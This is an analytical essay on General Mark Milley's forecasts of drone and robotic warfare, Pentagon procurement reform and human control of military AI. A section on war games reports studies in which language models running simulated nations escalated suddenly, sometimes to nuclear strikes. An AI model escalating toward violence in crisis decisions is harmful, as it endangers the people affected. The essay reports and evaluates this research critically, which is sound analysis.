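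Milley traced the concept to AirLand Battle, the plan the US Army adopted in 1982 for stopping a larger Soviet force in Europe. AirLand Battle combined ground attacks with air strikes on the Soviet units coming up behind the front, but it gave navies no significant role and left the Army and Air Force disagreeing about who should control long-range weapons. Milley also listed assumptions that planners had since dropped and that he thought were no longer safe. In 1996 they had aimed for dominance in every kind of fighting, and in 2005 they had assumed that American forces could move freely.

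Two of the tenets are hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Linking sensors and weapons across all the services requires a lot of communication, but Milley's small units must be able to fight when communications fail. A force could be built to use the network when it works and rely on mission command when it fails. However, Milley's short definition of "agile control" does not specify who decides what in each case, which is what an officer would most need to know.

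Milley recognised that a concept changes nothing by itself. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which dates from 1986, turns ideas into official requirements. It has mostly worked from the bottom up, with combatant commands reporting what they lack and individual services proposing ways to fill the gaps. This favours problems that commanders have today, and Milley complained that the council had no "coach" with the authority to hold the whole team to account.

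Milley's remedy was a Joint Futures organization that would look beyond the Pentagon's five-year budget plan, write the next warfighting concepts and test them in experiments, with allies taking part from the start. Its leader would be the senior advocate for the future force and would have no responsibility for current crises. Milley's model was Army Futures Command, which he called proof that such a body could work. That claim was premature in 2023, when the command was five years old and had delivered few of its main weapons. He also did not say whether the new organization would control any money. Without some control over budgets, its leader could still lose arguments to the services, which pay for the weapons.

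Pete Hegseth has since taken a different approach, announcing in September 2026 an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to be established by October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary law. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would have "service-like authorities" and would combine buying with operations, so that soldiers and engineers could adapt equipment together. That gives it more practical power than Milley specified for his organisation, but its remit is narrower because it covers one family of technology, while Milley wanted someone to weigh all technologies against each other.

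### Buying, organising and training

In *Foreign Affairs*, Milley and Schmidt repeated the distinction between war's nature and its character but wrote with more alarm. They said American troops were not fully ready to fight where an enemy can see every move, and that F-35 fighters and Abrams tanks might struggle against swarms of cheap drones. They warned that Chinese hypersonic missiles could sink American aircraft carriers before the ships left Pearl Harbor. The Navy bases no carriers there, though carriers do visit.

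Most of Milley and Schmidt's concrete proposals concern how the Pentagon buys technology. It works in ten-year procurement cycles, which can commit it to a product long after the technology is outdated, so they want shorter contracts. They also want more suppliers. Five large companies received over 30 per cent of the department's contract money in 2022, while companies backed by venture capital got less than one per cent of its contracts in 2023. Milley and Schmidt think the shares should be "far more equal", and they cite Ukraine, where a government programme supported dozens of small drone companies.

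The two men explained the reform differently in a radio interview that August. In KSJD's *Why the US isn't ready for the wars of the future*, a transcript of the National Public Radio broadcast, Schmidt said that software firms release the simplest useful product and improve it every week, and that Ukrainians were changing their equipment every three to six weeks. Milley said he agreed, but he then said that leaders should first understand the change, then write an operational concept and work out what kind of force it requires, before changing what they buy. These methods can conflict. The Joint Warfighting Concept took four years, during which a Ukrainian drone maker could have changed its product dozens of times. Milley's method makes sense for ships and aircraft, which last for decades, and Schmidt's makes sense for drones and software.

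Schmidt also suggested letting the military spend five or ten per cent of its budget on entirely new ideas. Milley liked this but thought it would be very hard to get Congress, the executive branch and industry to agree.

The essay calls for a more flexible chain of command and more freedom for small, mobile units, possibly modelled on special forces. Soldiers would learn to operate drones and use AI, and their leaders would train to make important combat decisions themselves. Milley knew this model well from his years with a 12-man team. Such teams work because their soldiers are carefully selected and very experienced, and an army of several hundred thousand people cannot fill its ranks with such soldiers. It could still copy some of the teams' habits, such as trusting sergeants with more decisions.

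David Petraeus, another retired general, and Isaac Flanagan later argued in *Foreign Affairs* that organisation matters more than the number of machines. Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype* reported their view that armies that treat autonomy as a gadget will lose to armies that redesign command around it. Milley drew a very similar lesson from the 1930s, but he and Schmidt gave organisation and training only one paragraph.

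### What the cost figures leave out

Milley and Schmidt write in their essay that ten simple drones, each steered through a camera and costing about $500, can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank. The tank costs about 2,000 times as much as the ten drones combined.

The comparison holds even if most drones miss. If it took 100 drones to stop the tank, the attack would cost $50,000, and the tank would still cost 200 times as much. If it took 1,000, the tank would cost 20 times as much. The tank's price is doubtful, since most estimates for Russia's modern T-90M are below $5 million, but even at half the price it would cost far more than the drones.

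The figures leave out more important considerations. The drones need trained operators, who are also targets, and often other drones to find the tank first. The crew of a stopped tank may escape, and the army may recover and repair the tank. Above all, the figures compare the price of a tank with the price of stopping one, and don't include what it would cost to do the tank's job another way. An army that wants to take a defended village needs something that can carry a large gun forward under fire, and a $500 drone can't do that.

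Their second example is Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024. They estimate that the attack cost Iran no more than $100 million and that intercepting it cost Israel and the United States more than $2 billion. This comparison leaves out the value of what the interceptors protected. Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles, but the defenders stopped nearly all of them and the attack did little damage. One of the targets was an air base that houses Israeli F-35s, which cost roughly $100 million each. Saving 20 of them would have offset $2 billion, before counting any lives saved.

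The ratio matters more if the attacks continue. Ten such attacks would cost Iran up to $1 billion and the defenders more than $20 billion, and the defenders would probably run short of interceptors before money. Milley and Schmidt are right that defenders need cheaper ways to shoot down drones, but their figures do not show that the defence in April cost more than it was worth.

### Objections

Austin Bay, a newspaper columnist and retired Army Reserve colonel, replied within two days of the essay's publication. In *Milley and Schmidt Consider Wars of the Future* (2024), he said the theme was old because the United States had been hunting terrorists with Predator drones for more than two decades. Bay missed what was new in Ukraine, where both sides use cheap drones by the thousand. The Predator was an expensive aircraft that a rich country flew against enemies who could seldom shoot it down.

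Bay made a stronger point when he called the essay's central forecast "a supposition". Milley and Schmidt wrote that future wars would no longer be about who has the most people or the best jets, ships and tanks, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that drones have become important. Bay added that counter-drone weapons such as microwave emitters were appearing, and that the US Air Force and Navy can destroy enemy air defences, which neither Russia nor Ukraine can do.

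Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, developed the point about airpower in *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that neither side in Ukraine controls the air, and that neither has been able to manoeuvre with large forces of tanks, infantry and artillery since mid-2023. Instead, small groups of infantry attack fixed lines through minefields, and short-range drones are very effective against these groups. In his view, drones dominate in Ukraine partly because both armies lack other capabilities that the United States has.

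But aircraft are vulnerable on the ground. In June 2025 Ukraine hid more than 100 attack drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and struck bombers parked at their bases. The Ukrainian government said the attack caused about $7 billion in damage and hit a third of Russia's long-range bombers, figures that Donilon and a co-author repeated in *Foreign Affairs*. American officials estimated that about ten aircraft had been destroyed. Destroying even ten aircraft with such cheap weapons is remarkable, and an air force that expects to control the sky must first protect its parked planes.

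The cost argument is also harder to make for a war over Taiwan. The strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest, far beyond the range of a $500 drone. CNAS concluded that Pacific distances put the United States at a significant disadvantage because it needs long-range drones, which cost more. Milley and Schmidt acknowledged that Taiwan would need different machines, including underwater drones and aerial ones that can fly farther, but they gave no prices.

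The essay also underrates the importance of troop numbers. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that when countries fight for their existence with similar technology, each side escalates until the war demands large numbers of people. Milley made a similar point in a talk on Ukraine six months before the essay, when he warned that an invader can easily trigger "a nation-at-arms" by fighting a whole people (The Washington Times, 2024). That warning is hard to reconcile with a future in which massing the most people no longer matters.

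General Dan Caine, the current chairman, shares Milley's diagnosis but has not adopted his forecast. Harper (2026) reported in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* that Caine told an Air Force audience that autonomous systems would hunt American formations and that the price of killing was falling daily. He asked for a "high-low mix", meaning some expensive weapons and many cheap ones. Caine's view fits the evidence so far better than Milley's.

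The most hostile review, *Mark Milley's Last Mistake* in the newsletter Forever Wars, called the 2023 article gibberish. It complained that Milley listed drones, robots, sensors, AI and long-range weapons without saying which mattered most. It also said that getting the services to work together had been official policy for at least 40 years, and that he ignored climate change, which will affect where navies and armies can operate.

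Milley's own article helps to show that the idea is old. He quoted a 1996 plan under which the armed forces would, by 2010, stop relying on massed troops and achieve "massed effects in other ways". His proposal for scattered units that combine their fire is much the same idea, 27 years later. Better sensors and cheaper drones may make it work this time, but he should have explained why the earlier attempts fell short.

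The complaint about priorities is also fair. Milley told the services to modernise or get rid of older systems but did not name any. The newsletter did not discuss his Joint Futures organization, which was his answer to who should choose. As serving chairman, he had reason not to name a programme to cancel, since doing so would have started a fight with a service and its supporters in Congress. He no longer had that excuse a year later, but the *Foreign Affairs* essay does not name a ship, aircraft or tank programme to cut either.

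The essay asks the Pentagon to give more business to new companies, and in the same passage discloses that Schmidt "has been a longtime investor in defense technology companies", without naming any of them. Forbes had reported in January 2024 that he was setting up a company, White Stork, to build AI-guided attack drones, so the advice could have benefited him directly. The note on Milley lists his university posts but leaves out JPMorgan.

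None of this makes the advice wrong, and a chapter from the Hoover Institution also found that American drones were too expensive and too few for a war with China. Milley had published most of the military argument a year before the essay, although that article twice cited a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt chairs. The recommendation to shift contract money towards start-ups deserves the most caution, because Schmidt's interest is most direct there and the essay offers little evidence for it beyond Ukraine's example.

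## Forecasts of robotic forces and human control of weapons

Milley's forecasts about robots became much bolder between 2020 and 2024. In December 2020 he told Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that crewless tank units and pilotless air squadrons were "theoretically conceivable", but added, "I'm not saying it's going to happen." Garamone also reported, in *Milley Makes Case for U.S. Military Keeping Up With Global, Technology Changes*, Milley's estimate that advanced societies would make significant use of such technologies sometime between the mid-2030s and mid-century.

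About a year and a half later he told West Point's graduating class, "You'll be fighting with robotic tanks and ships and airplanes." Protothema's *Top US General tells cadets to prepare for future war with robots*, a repost of a Daily Mail story, took "with" to mean "against", but he could equally have meant "alongside". In 2023 he began to include figures in his forecasts.

| Date | Venue | Forecast | Years implied |
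|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Brookings Institution | Significant use of robotics, AI and related technologies; crewless units possible in theory | Mid-2030s to about 2050 |
| May 2022 | West Point | Graduates will fight "with" robotic tanks, ships and aircraft | None given |
| March 2023 | Eurasia Group Foundation podcast | Much of the world's armies, navies and air forces robotic within 15 years, if not sooner | By 2038 |
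| June 2023 | National Press Club | At least a third of advanced militaries robotic in 10 to 15 years | 2033–38 |
| June 2024 | Washington Post Live | Sophisticated militaries "become robotic" in 10 to 15 years, though not entirely | 2034–39 |
| July 2024 | Axios event | 25 per cent to a third of the US military robotic in 10 to 15 years | 2034–39 |

Garamone's *Milley Makes Case for Rules-Based Order, Deterrence in New Era* reports that Milley gave a third as the minimum robotic share of forces in his Press Club speech. A year later, it was his maximum. Ceder, who covered the Axios event for Army Times, quoted him as saying "my guess is a third, maybe 25% to a third". Milley offered no calculation. He also kept saying "10 to 15 years", which moved the deadline from 2038 to 2039. That is a small change, but the forecast could never be proved wrong if he kept extending the deadline this way.

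Milley told *60 Minutes* in October 2023, in an interview quoted by Fox News, that he suspected AI would be "optimized for command and control" within 10 to 15 years at most, or by 2038. Milley and Schmidt wrote in their August 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay that ground robots would probably lead the first phase of any future war, but they gave no date.

### What counts as a third

Milley never specified what he was counting. If the Army added 1,500 small drones to a brigade with 4,000 soldiers and 500 crewed vehicles, and the brigade kept all its soldiers and crewed vehicles, three quarters of its vehicles and aircraft would be robotic. If drones flew 400 of its next 1,000 scouting and attack missions, the brigade would be 40 per cent robotic by mission.

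Measured by the number of aircraft, the forecast had nearly come true in the air long before Milley made it. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2012 that crewed aircraft had fallen from 95 per cent of the US military's total in 2005 to 69 per cent. Most of the uncrewed aircraft were Ravens, small scouting drones that a soldier launches by hand. Nobody would have called the US military of 2012 a third robotic, so Milley must have had a stricter measure in mind.

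Replacing 25 per cent to a third of the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the United States military, if that is how Milley's forecast is counted, would remove between 325,000 and 430,000 of them. Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* quoted him as saying that the number of human troops "will probably be reduced as you move toward robotic systems". No reduction of hundreds of thousands of troops was under way in 2026. That September, Pete Hegseth announced a 20 per cent cut in the number of generals and admirals, and in the same speech he promised a new base for 15,000 to 20,000 troops.

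Milley's prediction looks most accurate when judged by the missions robots perform. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told The Washington Times (2026) that the Army wants robots instead of soldiers to make first contact with an enemy. Three divisions and an engineer brigade were testing the idea, and an uncrewed Ripsaw M5 vehicle had cleared mines on its own in a demonstration. If this works, robots could carry out a large share of the Army's most dangerous tasks by the mid-2030s while the number of soldiers hardly changes. That would be a major change in how armies fight, and it is probably the most sensible version of what Milley predicted.

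The Pentagon's budget requests show how quickly its priorities have moved. It requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 fiscal year, about 240 times the $225.9 million for 2026, according to DefenseScoop. The request is still less than 4 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that Trump proposed, and it needs approval from Congress. Budget share is also a poor test of Milley's forecast, because small drones are so cheap that an army could use a tiny part of its budget to buy more of them than it has crewed vehicles.

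### The position in 2026

General Dan Caine, the current chairman, said at Vanderbilt University in April 2026 that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do". Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026) reported that he also said probably everyone in the room used a language model every day, but the same was not true in the Pentagon. Milley and Schmidt had expected the next major conflict to bring AI into every part of military planning, and the department was evidently some way from that.

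The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September is still mostly a plan. For its first year, a team called Project Agincourt is to test ways to link soldiers with entrepreneurs and move money closer to front-line units. Owen West, who runs the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Vincent reported that the services were also creating new job specialties for people who work with autonomous systems. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that the services will also set up their own component commands.

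U.S. Southern Command had already announced a separate body with the same name in April, for operations in Latin America and the Caribbean (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). David Petraeus praised Hegseth's command but said the country had to prepare faster (Livingstone, 2026, *US military needs 'urgent revolutionary institutional change' to prepare for modern war*). If Hegseth's command opens on schedule in October 2027, it will do so about seven years before the earliest date in Milley's July 2024 forecast.

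The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a better test of Milley's views on AI than of his views on robots. Crewed American destroyers fired Tomahawk missiles on the first day, much as American ships had done against Iraq in 1991, but the way targets were chosen had changed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said in March that AI tools were doing in seconds what had taken hours or even days. He also said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

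One strike in the opening hours hit a school in the town of Minab and killed many people, and members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI in the attack. Their question is not evidence that AI chose the target, but it shows why Cooper's assurance about final decisions is not enough, because a person can make the final decision to strike based on wrong information.

### Human in the loop

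In June 2023, Milley similarly told National Public Radio that American policy was "to ensure that humans remain in the decision-making loop" (Michigan Public, *The U.S.' top general reflects on the changing face of war*, 2023). He added that adversaries did not necessarily have the same policy. A year later, at the Axios event, he said a human must always be in charge when military robots use lethal force.

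Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The directive lets the military build such weapons if senior officials approve them, and the Congressional Research Service has repeatedly pointed out that US policy does not prohibit them.

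Suppose a commander launches a drone with orders to destroy any enemy radar it finds in an area during the next two hours. The drone finds one and attacks it. A human chose the area, the type of target and the time limit, and that may well satisfy the directive. But nobody approved the attack on that radar, so no human was in the loop in the usual sense.

Some weapons can fire with even less delay. The Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since 1980, can detect and shoot at an incoming missile on its own once the crew switches it to automatic mode. The directive exempts many defensive weapons of this kind from the special approval process if an operator supervises them.

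Milley's statement is defensible only if the "decision-making loop" includes the decision to switch a weapon on, and most listeners would not have understood it that way. He had good reason to know the difference, because his deputy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, is one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon develops or fields it. The government set a stricter rule for nuclear weapons in its 2022 policy review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

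His contrast between the United States and its adversaries is also doubtful, at least for China. In the 2024 essay, he and Schmidt wrote that China had created an AI commander with supreme authority in virtual war games, but that Beijing prohibited AI from making choices in live situations. They thought this might change, but by their account China's stated rule was at least as strict as the American one.

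The 2023 directive was still in use in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in the published terms of an agreement with the Pentagon. Its rival Anthropic had refused to lift its ban on using its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Defense One, the Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the White House told federal agencies to phase out its tools. A judge temporarily blocked both measures in late March.

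If American policy already required a person to approve every shot, Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would not have restricted the Pentagon any further. The dispute shows that officials wanted to keep the option of using such weapons. It does not prove that they planned to use them, since the department may simply have objected to a supplier setting limits on how it fights.

Milley told the Axios audience, "I lean toward humans in the loop," and said he expected people to have to confront the question over the next decade or so. He said people had an ethical framework for their decisions, while technology had no morality. He also said AI systems might command robots, and he could imagine a robot making its own decisions. He asked, "Is that something the world wants?" but did not answer.

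Frank Kendall, who was secretary of the Air Force under Biden and had flown in an F-16 under AI control, has been less hesitant. In July 2026, he compared machines with human operators and concluded, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the commander of Army Cyber Command, said in October that the command was constantly refining human oversight of AI (Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

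### Lavender and the Soviet false alarm

The August 2024 essay is Milley's fullest statement on the dangers of military AI, and he does not appear to have published a later one. His and Schmidt's main example of weak oversight was Gaza, where they said the Israeli military used a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants and bombed their homes. They cited a report by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* that people spent about 20 seconds authorising each attack. The essay does not mention that the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

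*+972*'s sources said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the entire list in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the error rate held, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. On this account a person approved every target, so the arrangement had the human in the loop that Milley leaned towards, but his own example shows that this safeguard can do almost nothing.

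The essay's other historical case is from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. Milley and Schmidt conclude that a human must remain in charge, because in future "there might not be a human to double-check the system's work".

Petrov had several minutes and evidence besides the alarm. The system reported only five missiles, which made little sense as the start of a nuclear war, and ground radar did not confirm them. An officer with 20 seconds and only a computer's recommendation has neither the time nor the evidence that Petrov had.

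People also make fatal mistakes when the machine's information is correct. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported it was descending towards them. Human judgment is valuable when people have time and independent information, and the *Vincennes* crew had very little time.

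The essay also says that in 2020 a Turkish-made drone in Libya may have carried out the first attack without human input. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any of them had selected a target by itself.

### The war games

Milley and Schmidt argue that AI could endanger humanity. They write that in war games, models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic tended to escalate suddenly to war, including nuclear war, more than human players did. They don't name a study, but their description closely matches two from early 2024.

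*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models from those three companies. In each game, copies of one model ran all eight imaginary countries, with no human players. Over 14 turns, the countries chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare, and the worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or behave safely.

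The human comparison probably comes from *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave teams of national security experts (214 people in all) an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the teams' decisions. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and the instructions. The researchers tested only OpenAI's models.

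The essay therefore seems to combine the companies and nuclear attacks from one study with the human players from the other. Neither study supports the whole sentence. It would be more accurate to say that models sometimes escalated without warning, and that some of OpenAI's models were more aggressive than experts in some conditions. These findings are still a good reason not to put a language model in charge of a crisis.

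Later work has not settled the matter. In 2025, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI found that seven models differed greatly in how readily they recommended escalation, so general claims about what "AI models" do in a crisis are risky. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of them, which is far worse than the 2024 results. However, Payne's games started from nuclear confrontations and had no human teams, so they cannot show whether people would have done better.

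### Testing, talks and speed

Milley and Schmidt want the United States to make sure its military AI can tell civilian from military targets, stays under human command and undergoes continuous testing in real-world conditions. They want other countries to adopt similar procedures, and would use economic restrictions to keep military AI from those that refuse. It would be hard to persuade other countries while the Pentagon's own directive leaves the meaning of "appropriate" human judgment so open.

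Testing is difficult to combine with the fast buying the essay also recommends. If engineers change a drone's software every few weeks, a test of last month's version may be of little use in judging this month's. The Pentagon would need more testers to keep up, but in May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office by about half.

They welcomed the first official talks between the United States and China about AI risks, held in Geneva in May 2024, and hoped that even agreement on shared terms might lead to something larger. An early result came that November, when Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addresses the worst danger described in the essay but does not cover drones or conventional missiles.

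Speed is the hardest problem for human control of weapons. Milley expects the side that decides faster to win, which makes time spent on human review a disadvantage. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that they were concerned about systems that only find and recommend targets as well as autonomous weapons.

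How much speed matters depends on the target. A ship's crew has no time to discuss a missile that will arrive in 30 seconds, so they must decide in advance when the gun may fire by itself. A planned strike on a building leaves more time for review. American forces said they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of work, which 21 people could do in one eight-hour shift. A large headquarters can easily spare that many people, so hurried approvals of planned strikes on fixed targets usually result from choices about staffing and priorities.

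Milley's two aims do conflict over moving targets, which fall between these cases. A truck carrying a missile launcher may drive away while an officer confirms what it is. If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone must abort its attack or strike without approval. An army that requires human approval will lose some of these targets, and Milley never said how many he would accept losing.

The essay's phrase "human command" may offer a solution, since it does not require a person to approve each shot. It resembles the mission command that Milley wants for small units. But a lieutenant who finds children in a building can recognise that an order to attack it no longer makes sense, and can face a court martial for attacking anyway. A drone cannot be punished, and its ability to recognise the children depends on the testing that Milley and Schmidt ask for.
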